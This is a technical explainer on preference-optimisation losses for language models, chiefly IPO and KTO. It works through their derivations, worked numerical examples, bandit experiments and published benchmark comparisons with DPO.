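IPO replaces the logit with the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The reward for a response becomes its average win rate against μ:

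p*(y ≻ μ) = E[ p*(y ≻ y′) ], with y′ drawn from μ

A win rate can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy even when preferences are certain. IPO was designed to train directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, instead of estimating these win rates and maximising them by reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy. Write h(y, y′) for the margin between two responses, meaning the log-ratio of y minus that of y′. Taking the ratio of the best policy's probabilities for y and y′ removes the normalising constant, and taking logarithms leaves one equation for each pair:

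h(y, y′) = ( p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ

A policy that satisfies all these equations is optimal. To find it, square the error in each equation and average over pairs drawn from μ:

E[ ( h(y, y′) − ( p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ )² ]

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this loss has a single minimum if μ and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses. If the reference model can produce a response that μ never does, the loss does not constrain that response's probability.

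The loss still requires the win rates, which nobody observes directly. The next step replaces the difference in win rates with a single label I, equal to 1 if the person preferred y and 0 otherwise:

E[ ( h(y, y′) − I/τ )² ]

For an individual pair, the label's average is p*(y ≻ y′), which generally differs from the difference in win rates. The two losses nevertheless differ only by a constant. To see why, write s(y) for the log-ratio and p(y) for the win rate, so that h(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′). After expanding the squares, the only terms that could depend differently on the policy are the averages of h times each target:

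- With the label, the average is E[s(y) p(y)] − E[s(y′)(1 − p(y′))]. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, this equals E[s(y)(2p(y) − 1)].
- With the win rates, the average is 2E[s(y) p(y)] − 2E[s(y)] E[p(y)]. The average win rate is ½ by symmetry, so this is also E[s(y)(2p(y) − 1)].

The argument requires the two responses in each pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. Many datasets break this condition, for example by pairing outputs from two different models. The loss can still be used on such data, but its optimum may not be the policy that ΨPO defines.

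The identity is also special because a single yes-or-no label is an unbiased estimate of the preference probability. The expected value of any function of that label is linear in the probability, so one label can't give an unbiased estimate of a nonlinear function such as the logit.

Every labelled pair supplies two data points. In the order (y_w, y_l) the label is 1, and in the order (y_l, y_w) it is 0. Writing h for the margin of y_w over y_l and averaging the two squared errors gives

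½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO = E[ ( margin − 1/(2τ) )² ]

The published paper multiplies this loss by τ, while the 2023 preprint by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues doesn't. The factor leaves the minimum unchanged but scales the gradient. With it, the initial slope with respect to the margin is −1 for any τ. Without it, the slope is −1/τ, so reducing τ from 1 to 0.1 makes the first updates ten times as large unless the optimiser compensates.

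Some later papers use the name ΨPO for something else. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines it as a loss that applies a convex function Ψ to β times the policy's margin, with Ψ(z) = −log σ(z) for DPO and Ψ(z) = (z − 1)² for IPO. The original ΨPO instead maximises an objective in which Ψ acts on people's preference probabilities, and IPO is the case where Ψ is the identity. The two versions of IPO also have different target margins, 1/β in the later paper and 1/(2τ) in the original, so setting β or τ to 0.1 gives a target of 10 in the later version and 5 in the original.

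### Where IPO stops

The two-response case shows how IPO handles a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, and both μ and the reference model choose each response half the time. Against responses drawn from μ, y₁ always beats y₂ and wins half its comparisons with itself, so its win rate is 0.75. The win rate of y₂ is 0.25. IPO's optimal policy therefore has a margin of 0.5/τ and gives y₁ a probability of σ(1/(2τ)). This probability is 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 73% at τ = 0.5 and 52% at τ = 5, whereas DPO's optimum is 100% at every β.

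For a less certain preference, let p be the chance that people choose y₁. IPO's optimal margin is then (p − ½)/τ, while DPO's is the log-odds of p divided by β:

| Chance that people prefer y₁ | DPO margin at β = 1 | IPO margin at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

The first two rows show that β and τ are on different scales. Near 50%, the log-odds rise four times as fast as the probability, so DPO needs a β about four times IPO's τ to reach the same margin. Comparing the methods with β equal to τ therefore makes IPO look more conservative even when no preference is close to certain.

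The earlier worked example of DPO had β = 0.1 and ended with a margin of 5. With τ = 0.1, IPO's target is also 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5, so its gradient on that pair would be zero. DPO's weight was still 0.378, so further training would continue to widen the margin. The table gives the strength of the update that widens the margin, as a share of its initial strength:

| Margin | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
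|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 76% | 0% |
| 10 | 54% | −100% |
| 30 | 9% | −500% |

A negative value means that the update narrows the margin. IPO therefore reduces a pair's margin if updates on other pairs have raised it above the target.

However, IPO gives every pair with one label the same target margin, whether the preferred response was far better or only slightly better. It can distinguish strong preferences from weak ones only through people's disagreement on the same pair or on pairs that the network treats alike. Like DPO, IPO constrains only the margin, so the preferred response can still become less likely.

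### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on small bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions. These problems have no prompts or tokens, and the policy can adjust each action's probability separately. For the three-action problems, they trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

The first dataset contains one comparison for every pair of actions: y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c, and y_a beat y_c. DPO converged to always choosing y_a at every value of τ they tried. IPO kept a mixture when τ was large. The minimum of the IPO loss is easy to calculate here. The three targets of 1/(2τ) can't all hold, because the margin of y_a over y_c must be the sum of the other two margins. The best compromise is 1/(3τ) between neighbours and 2/(3τ) between y_a and y_c. With a uniform reference model, this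 gives

| τ | y_a | y_b | y_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |

The second experiment was meant to show that DPO eliminates any action that never wins, whereas IPO lowers its probability by an amount that depends on τ. However, the dataset given in both the paper and its preprint can't produce that result. It consists of two comparisons between y_a and y_b, and each wins one. Because y_c never appears, both losses have zero gradient for its logit, the adjustable number that sets its probability. The two labels also cancel, so a policy that starts at the reference model is already at the minimum of both losses.

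A misprint seems likely, because adding a comparison that y_c lost would produce the behaviour described. The claim about DPO is sound either way. If an action lost every comparison it appeared in, lowering its probability always reduces the DPO loss. More generally, DPO has no finite optimum if the actions can be split into two groups and one group won every recorded comparison between them.

A third experiment used four actions with more complicated preferences. Each row of the next table gives an action's chance of beating the others. The first three form a cycle, in which y₁ usually beats y₂, y₂ usually beats y₃ and y₃ usually beats y₁, while y₄ beats each of them 75% of the time. The last three columns are calculated from these probabilities, assuming that all pairs are equally common:

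| | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Against y₄ | Average win rate | Average log-odds | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −1.15 | −0.54 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The paper reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO chose y₄ and DPO chose y₁, and attributes DPO's choice to y₁'s 99% win rate against y₂. But DPO's choice doesn't follow from uniformly sampled pairs. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each action's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, so the fitted scores rank the actions by average win rate. y₄ ranks first with 0.69, compared with 0.50 for y₁. Even the logit version of ΨPO, which gives the 99% result more influence, favours y₄.

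DPO could rank y₁ first if comparisons between y₁ and y₂ made up nearly all the data, but the paper mentions no such imbalance. The two methods should instead differ in how strongly they favour y₄. With a uniform reference model and τ = β = 0.1, IPO's optimum gives y₄ 78% probability and DPO's gives it more than 99.9%. Part of that gap comes from the difference in scale.

The largest test had 1,000 actions and no real preferences, since each action had a 50% chance of beating any other. It used 1,000 random comparisons, an average of two per action. By chance, about 230 actions would appear only as losers and about as many only as winners. DPO gave some actions probabilities as low as e⁻⁵⁷, and raising τ helped little. IPO also overfitted at low τ, but at higher τ its policy stayed close to uniform. In a related test with 100 actions, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number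 of comparisons grew from 100 to 1,000, but IPO needed far fewer comparisons.

Those two tests favour cautious methods by design, because the correct answer was the uniform policy, which was also the reference model. A method that learned nothing would have scored perfectly. The tests are good evidence that DPO can treat noise as a certain preference, but they don't measure how much real signal IPO loses by avoiding this error.

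### How the choice of opponents changes the answer

Under Bradley-Terry, DPO with unlimited data recovers the same reward differences whichever pairs people compare, provided the comparisons link all the responses. IPO's optimum can still change with the choice of pairs, because it depends on win rates, and a response's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose response A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0. If μ produces only these two, equally often, IPO's margin between them at τ = 0.1 is 2.3. If μ also produces a very poor response C, with a score of −5, as often as each of the others, the margin falls to 1.6. Both A and B almost always beat C, which brings their win rates closer together.

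The order of A and B is still correct in that example. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that IPO ranks responses correctly under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that when people prefer A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of the other two. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition.

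Without it, IPO can rank the wrong response first. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C, each by 51% to 49%, and prefer B to C by 99% to 1%. A is a Condorcet winner, since a majority prefers it to each alternative. But if all three are equally common in μ, A's win rate is 51% and B's is 66%, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. DPO would also rank B first, since a Bradley-Terry fit to uniformly sampled pairs ranks by win rate too.

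Chen and colleagues show that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this problem for every set of preferences, but a suitable one exists whenever there is a Condorcet winner. In this example, C would have to make up less than about 2% of the samples. Finding such a distribution requires some prior knowledge of the preferences, and the paper leaves the method to future work.

The choice between A and B depends on the aim. IPO's objective is built on the aim of finding the response most likely to beat a typical alternative, which favours B. A is the better choice for someone who wants the response that a majority would prefer to every alternative.

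### Preferences that no score can represent

Both examples of non-Bradley-Terry preferences raise the question of how far preferences can depart from a model based on scores. Wills and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call triangle-curl. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that people prefer y to y′. For any three responses, add the log-odds around the triangle:

curl = f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁)

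If every f is a difference between two scores, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if the curl of every triangle is zero, every f can be written as a difference between two scores. Triangle-curl is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the same distribution. It is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

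In the earlier example, people prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, so Bradley-Terry implies 88% for A over C. The log-odds of the first two preferences are both 1. If the actual figure for A over C is also 73%, the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The order A, B, C is still consistent, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. If people instead prefer C to A 73% of the time, the preferences form a cycle and the curl is 3.

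The measure matters because it limits how low the DPO loss can go. Let the excess loss be the gap between the best loss that scores can achieve and the best loss of a model free to predict each pair separately. Wills and colleagues prove that, for a model with unlimited capacity,

excess loss ≤ (triangle-curl) / 24

They also prove a lower bound, which requires all the true and predicted preference probabilities to lie between δ and 1 − δ:

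excess loss ≥ (δ² / 6) × (triangle-curl)

With three equally common responses, two ninths of random triples contain all three. Triples with a repeated response have zero curl, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 times the squared curl. Setting δ to 0.2 gives the following values:

| Preference for A over C | Curl | Triangle-curl | Lower bound | Actual excess loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
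| 88% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.22 | 0.0015 | 0.0074 | 0.0093 |
| 27% (a cycle) | 3 | 2.00 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.083 |

The upper bound is close to the true value in these examples, while the lower bound is several times too small. A larger network can't reduce the excess loss, because the preferences themselves cause it. A smaller network would add a separate error, like the one in Gopalan's three-response example.

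The theory excludes preferences that hold with probability 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. It therefore doesn't directly cover the case that motivated IPO, which includes verdicts from tests that a program either passes or fails.

IPO still reduces each response to a single score. Its margin is a difference between two log-ratios, so the margins around any cycle of three responses add up to zero for every policy. If the preferences form a cycle of equal strength, all the win rates are equal and IPO, like DPO, leaves the policy at the reference model. IPO does drop the assumption that the logistic function connects scores to probabilities, and its optimum is well defined for any preferences.

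The zero-curl test of Wills and colleagues extends to other losses based on score differences, although their numerical bounds apply only to the logistic loss. For IPO, the ideal margin for a pair considered alone is (p − ½)/τ. Given three responses A, B and C, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. The ideal margins satisfy this if A is preferred to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 96%, but not if the last figure is 88%, as Bradley-Terry implies. IPO therefore can't match every pair exactly even when Bradley-Terry holds. Its objective concerns average win rates, so this isn't a failure by its own standard.

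### IPO in full-size language models

The original paper contains no experiments with language models. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) have since made the broadest comparison, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and several other losses. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts, following general instructions and solving mathematics problems. For the main comparisons on summaries and instructions, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates.

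After this tuning, every other method performed about as well as DPO or worse, and many advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared. The most important factor was whether a loss compares the two responses in a pair, as IPO and DPO both do, or scores each one separately. This suggests that IPO's protection against infinite margins has little practical value when developers tune DPO well. A plausible reason is that training usually stops before the margins grow large enough for the difference to matter.

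By contrast, as described earlier, Gopalan and colleagues found that IPO did better than DPO on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. But MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, whereas Gorbatovski's team judged instruction-following by how often a model's answers won comparisons. A method that does better on one may not do better on the other.

Evidence is also mixed on how carefully developers must choose the penalty strength. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles with 86,000 preference pairs. DPO needed a large β to remain stable, and even its best setting didn't beat the fine-tuned starting model on unfamiliar puzzles. IPO's accuracy varied little with β. The paper's main text says IPO outperformed the starting model on unfamiliar puzzles, but a figure caption says neither method improved generalisation.

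By contrast, *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) found IPO particularly sensitive to β. Its experiments used models that match images with text, so they are weaker evidence about language models. Some sensitivity is unsurprising because β directly sets the margin at which IPO stops. With unanimous labels, DPO's final margin depends more on how long training lasts.

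Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, adapted IPO to raise a policy's win rate on one criterion, such as helpfulness, while limiting how often its responses lose on another, such as safety. They report a good balance between the two kinds of criterion in experiments with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Methods built on IPO's objective can therefore be useful at that scale, but these experiments don't settle whether plain IPO is better than plain DPO.

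## KTO: learning from single responses labelled good or bad

KTO, unlike DPO and IPO, learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived it from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. They revised the proofs in 2026 but left the main experiments unchanged.

### Gains and losses in prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people often don't choose the gamble with the highest expected monetary value. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its expected value is $60, but most people would give it up for much less.

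Prospect theory explains this with a value function, which converts an outcome z into its subjective value:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ (z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

The reference point z₀ separates gains from losses. When λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). When α is below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median values were λ = 2.25 and α = 0.88. With these values, winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5, while a second $100 of winnings adds only 48.4. The gamble above is then worth about $30.

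Later research has produced lower estimates of loss aversion. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites three meta-analyses that put λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The 1.07 estimate comes from reanalysing the data behind the 1.96 estimate, using only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size. At λ = 1.07, the gamble would be worth about $54.

The full theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes. Ethayarajh's team left it out because people never see the probabilities of a language model's responses. *Humanline*, which shares two authors with the KTO paper, restores the weighting function.

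### Human-aware losses

In an experiment on gambles, the outcome z is an amount of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace it with a response's implicit reward r̂(x, y), which is its log-ratio multiplied by a scaling factor. The reference point becomes the average implicit reward of other responses y′, drawn from some distribution Q. The "human value" of a response is then

v( r̂(x, y) − E[ r̂(x, y′) ] )

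where v can be any non-decreasing function. A human-aware loss, or HALO, is a weighted average of these values over the dataset, plus a constant. The function v, the weights, the scaling factor and the constant must not depend on the policy or the reference model, but Q may.

DPO fits this definition if the rejected response, y_l, is the reference point. Setting the scaling factor to β, v to log σ and every example's weight to −1, with Q always returning y_l, gives the DPO loss. The revised proof treats y_l as part of the prompt, so each pair becomes one example with its own reference point.

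Ordinary supervised fine-tuning isn't a HALO. When the policy and the reference model are identical, every log-ratio is zero, so a HALO has the same value for every model (0.693 for DPO), whereas the fine-tuning loss varies between models. The construction that shows DPO is a HALO doesn't work for IPO either, because IPO's loss rises again once the margin passes the target, and v can't reverse direction.

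The definition is looser than prospect theory, since it requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. DPO has a form of loss aversion, because log σ rises by 0.57 when β times the margin goes from 0 to 2 but falls by 1.43 when it goes from 0 to −2. However, its sensitivity to losses doesn't diminish, because log σ is almost linear for large negative margins.

To see whether being a HALO matters, the researchers trained seven models, Pythia with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama with 7 to 30 billion. They compared two HALOs, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two losses that don't meet the definition. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the responses used for supervised fine-tuning. The HALOs did at least as well as the other losses at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The experiment can't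 establish that meeting the definition caused the gap, because it compared only four losses and they differ in many other ways.

In that comparison, offline PPO used a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama. This suggested that a good-or-bad label might be enough.

### Building the loss

KTO starts from the log-ratio, written here as s(x, y). It then needs a reference point. DPO compares a response with one rejected alternative, but a single label comes with no alternative. KTO instead assumes that people judge a response against everything the policy might have produced. The reference point is therefore the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence:

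z₀ = KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The next piece is the value function. The original power function proved numerically unstable in training, and its slope is infinite at the reference point. Ethayarajh's team replaced it with the logistic function σ, which also flattens out for both large gains and large losses. A parameter β sets how quickly it flattens. Two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones, take the place of λ:

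v(x, y) = λ_D σ( β (s(x, y) − z₀) ) if y is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U σ( β (z₀ − s(x, y)) ) if y is undesirable

The loss is the average shortfall from the greatest possible value:

L_KTO = E[ λ_y − v(x, y) ]

where λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label.

Both weights default to 1, and the logistic function is symmetric around the reference point, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. DPO is closer to prospect theory in that respect. Prospect theory applies λ to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO sets the weight by label, so a desirable response keeps the weight λ_D even while its log-ratio is below z₀.

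### Estimating the reference point

Calculating z₀ exactly would mean sampling responses from the policy throughout training, which is the expense that offline methods avoid. KTO uses responses already in the batch and pairs each prompt with the next example's response. In a batch of four, it scores y₂ as an answer to x₁, y₃ as an answer to x₂, y₄ as an answer to x₃ and y₁ as an answer to x₄. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

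ẑ₀ = max( 0, average of s(xᵢ, yⱼ) )

The estimate is the average of the log-ratios, or 0 if that average is negative. Log-ratios of 3.1, 0.4, 2.7 and 1.8 give an estimate of 2.0, while −1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.7 average −0.5 and give an estimate of 0. All examples in the batch share the same estimate. The method requires at least two examples at a time and an extra forward pass.

The estimate is biased because a KL divergence averages over the policy's own responses, whereas this estimate uses dataset responses to other prompts. Its average can therefore be negative, which a true KL divergence can't be, so it is limited at zero. The limit reduces the variance of the estimate but adds an upward bias. Using each response with its own prompt would avoid the extra pass, but people often chose those responses as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their log-ratios tend to be unusually large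 in magnitude. The paper also argues that a person's reference point would be biased, since recent examples come to mind most easily. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that the two biases are alike.

No gradient passes through z₀, and the stated reason is stability. An undesirable response has a lower loss when z₀ is higher, so with a gradient through z₀ the policy could reduce that loss just by moving away from the reference model on unrelated text. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that without this gradient, training doesn't minimise the loss as written, which could in principle harm convergence.

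The fixed z₀ also weakens the paper's intuitive explanation of KTO, which is that a policy that crudely raises the probability of desirable responses also raises the KL divergence, so it makes no progress and has to learn what makes a response desirable. This is true of the value of the loss. But the update still pushes every desirable response up and every undesirable one down, and z₀ affects only how strongly.

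*Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, reports unstable rewards and gradients under KTO. It suggests that z₀ may make the loss flatten at the wrong point, and proposes a variant, KTO-S, with a corrected KL term. When developers first run supervised fine-tuning on the same good responses, the estimate of z₀ quickly falls to about zero, and they can simply set it to zero.

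### A desirable and an undesirable example

The log-ratios below are those of the worked example for DPO, +1 for the better response and −4 for the worse one. KTO treats them as two separate examples, which needn't share a prompt. Let β = 0.1, λ_D = λ_U = 1 and z₀ = 2. The weight in the last column is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(s − z₀). It multiplies β and the gradient of the response's log-probability:

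| Label | Log-ratio | Log-ratio minus z₀ | Loss at the start | Loss now | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 − σ(−0.1) = 0.525 | 0.249 |
| Undesirable | −4 | −6 | 0.5 | 1 − σ(0.6) = 0.354 | 0.229 |

The desirable response is 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, but its loss has gone up because it gained less than the policy's typical response, whose gain is represented by z₀. If z₀ had been 0, the loss would have fallen to 0.475.

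Both weights are still near their maximum of 0.25. With β = 0.1, a weight falls to half its maximum only when the log-ratio is about 18 away from z₀, so the reference point may have only a modest effect on the updates in ordinary training.

### Unbalanced labels and other settings

Real feedback rarely contains equal numbers of good and bad labels. For n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

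1 ≤ (λ_D n_D) / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

For a dataset with 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, with λ_U = 1, the rule gives a λ_D between 10 and 15, so the total weight of the good examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. This range comes from trial and error. A good-to-bad weight ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets and 1 to 1 on another. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters most, the paper suggests that a ratio below 1 may work better.

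The weights also determine how KTO treats a response that has both good and bad labels. If a share q of the labels are good, KTO raises the response's probability when qλ_D is greater than (1 − q)λ_U and lowers it when qλ_D is smaller. With equal weights, the threshold for q is 50%. With λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1, it is 1/11, or about 9%, which is the share of good labels in the 1:10 dataset. The lower end of the recommended range therefore makes KTO favour responses with a higher share of good labels than the dataset average. The drawback is that a response mislabelled as good also gets ten times the weight of one labelled bad.

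Of the other settings, the learning rate matters most. The best value for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best value for DPO. For models with about 8 billion parameters, the recommended default is 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. A β of 0.1 suits most cases. Lower values suit models already fine-tuned on the same data, and higher values, up to 0.5, suit models that are already strong.

### The experiments of 2024

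The first KTO experiments mostly used preference datasets because these were standard. The researchers split each pair into two examples, labelling the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. This discards the information about which responses were paired, which could put KTO at a disadvantage to DPO.

On the seven Pythia and Llama models, KTO after supervised fine-tuning was competitive with DPO after the same fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Models trained with DPO without fine-tuning gave much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations. KTO kept answers at roughly their original length, and on the two larger Llama models it did about as well without fine-tuning as with it. *Insights into Alignment* (2024)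 also found that skipping supervised fine-tuning on a Mistral model made little difference to KTO but did affect DPO and IPO.

The best-known results come from training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, HumanEval of short programming tasks (scored by pass@1) and BIG-Bench Hard of varied reasoning questions:

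| Training | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 28.8 | 6.1 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 29.5 | 51.6 |

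KTO's gain of 13.5 points over DPO on GSM8K is large. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, KTO's advantage of 0.8 points is about one problem. KTO also did better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following (12.5% against 7.8%), but worse on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 against 36.5).

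The lower rows show which parts of the loss mattered. Replacing σ with log σ, the curve that DPO uses, removed most of KTO's advantage on GSM8K and all of it on BIG-Bench Hard. These ablations support the logistic value function more strongly than z₀, whose removal lowered both scores by about 4 points. Reasoning performance collapsed with a linear value function, which doesn't limit how far the policy can push a response's probability. The parameter settings affected tasks differently. Lowering β to 0.01 raised HumanEval to 33.2, and halving λ_D cut BIG-Bench Hard to 30.5.

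KTO may still benefit from the hidden pairing when its training data comes from split pairs. To test this, the researchers randomly discarded desirable examples before training Llama 7B. With 90% of them gone and λ_D set to 13.33, KTO still beat DPO trained on the full dataset. They also used KTO to train Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, with only one response per prompt. This removed 72% of the data, but GPT-4 still preferred the model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on complete pairs and 65.2% for KTO on all the responses, though the margins of error overlap. Human judges, who made 214 comparisons for each model, found a wider gap between the full-data versions, with win rates of 72.9% for KTO and 62.1% for DPO.

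Unless stated otherwise, these runs used DPO's default learning rate for every method. KTO's best rate is several times higher, so the comparison probably understated how well KTO can perform. But the team took DPO's settings from the original DPO paper and didn't retune them for each new model and dataset, so DPO may also have performed better with tuning.

### Extreme examples and noisy labels

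The paper offers theoretical reasons why KTO could beat DPO on the same data. One is that KTO's gradient vanishes for a response whose log-ratio is very far from z₀ in either direction. The table compares the weight of a desirable response in KTO with the weight of a pair in DPO. The first column is β(s − z₀) for KTO and β times the margin for DPO:

| Value inside σ | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
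| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

DPO and KTO both make small updates on examples the policy already gets right. On examples it gets badly wrong, DPO makes its largest updates and KTO makes almost none. This keeps KTO from learning mislabelled examples, but also from learning correctly labelled ones that are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. They expect DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise.

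This protection doesn't work at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and correct and incorrect labels have the same weight. With β = 0.1, a value of −6 also requires a log-ratio 60 below z₀, and few mislabelled responses may ever get that far.

KTO has another source of robustness that works from the first step. When both weights are 1, a response's loss under the label "good" and its loss under the label "bad" add up to 1. Suppose random errors flip a share ε of the labels. If the loss under the correct label is ℓ, the expected loss becomes

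(1 − ε) ℓ + ε (1 − ℓ) = ε + (1 − 2ε) ℓ

With 20% of labels flipped, the average gradient shrinks to 60% of its size but keeps its direction. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for losses on preference pairs. DPO's logistic loss lacks this property, which may help explain why replacing σ with log σ hurt performance so much in the ablation. The argument assumes that labelling errors are random. If annotators consistently mark confident wrong answers as good, KTO will train the model to give them.

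Rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy, as the derivation of DPO showed. In a second theoretical result, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that such rewards can still give responses different human values, so maximising the likelihood of preferences needn't maximise human value. The revised theorem assumes that the reference point z₀ stays fixed when the reward shifts. But the paper defines z₀ as an average reward, so it would shift by the same amount and leave the human values unchanged. The result therefore gives little support to KTO.

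### Contradictory preferences

The last theorem considers one prompt with two possible responses. A majority p of people prefer y_a, and the rest prefer y_b. DPO's optimal policy nevertheless makes y_b the more likely response if

π_ref(y_a) / π_ref(y_b) < ( (1 − p) / p )^(1/β)

With equal weights, a KTO update always increases the probability of y_a relative to y_b. The paper concludes that KTO has the better worst-case outcome.

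For p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 0.017. DPO therefore favours the minority's choice only if the reference model made y_b at least 58 times as likely as y_a. This is a difference of 4.05 in log-probability, which for two 200-token responses is an average of only 0.02 per token. With β = 0.5, the threshold falls to 2.25 times as likely.

As in the earlier example of a 52% preference, reinforcement learning with the same KL penalty and the true reward reaches the same compromise, so this is not a defect peculiar to DPO. DPO also responds to the majority. At its optimum, the odds of y_a over y_b are 58 times higher than in the reference model.

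The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a single KTO step, but DPO's first step from the reference model also raises the relative probability of y_a. Comparing the two final policies is fairer, and KTO's can be derived from the paper's proof. KTO's gradient raises the relative probability of y_a at every point, whatever the value of z₀, so training never reaches an equilibrium. Given enough steps, the probability of y_a approaches 100%, even if only 51% of people prefer it.

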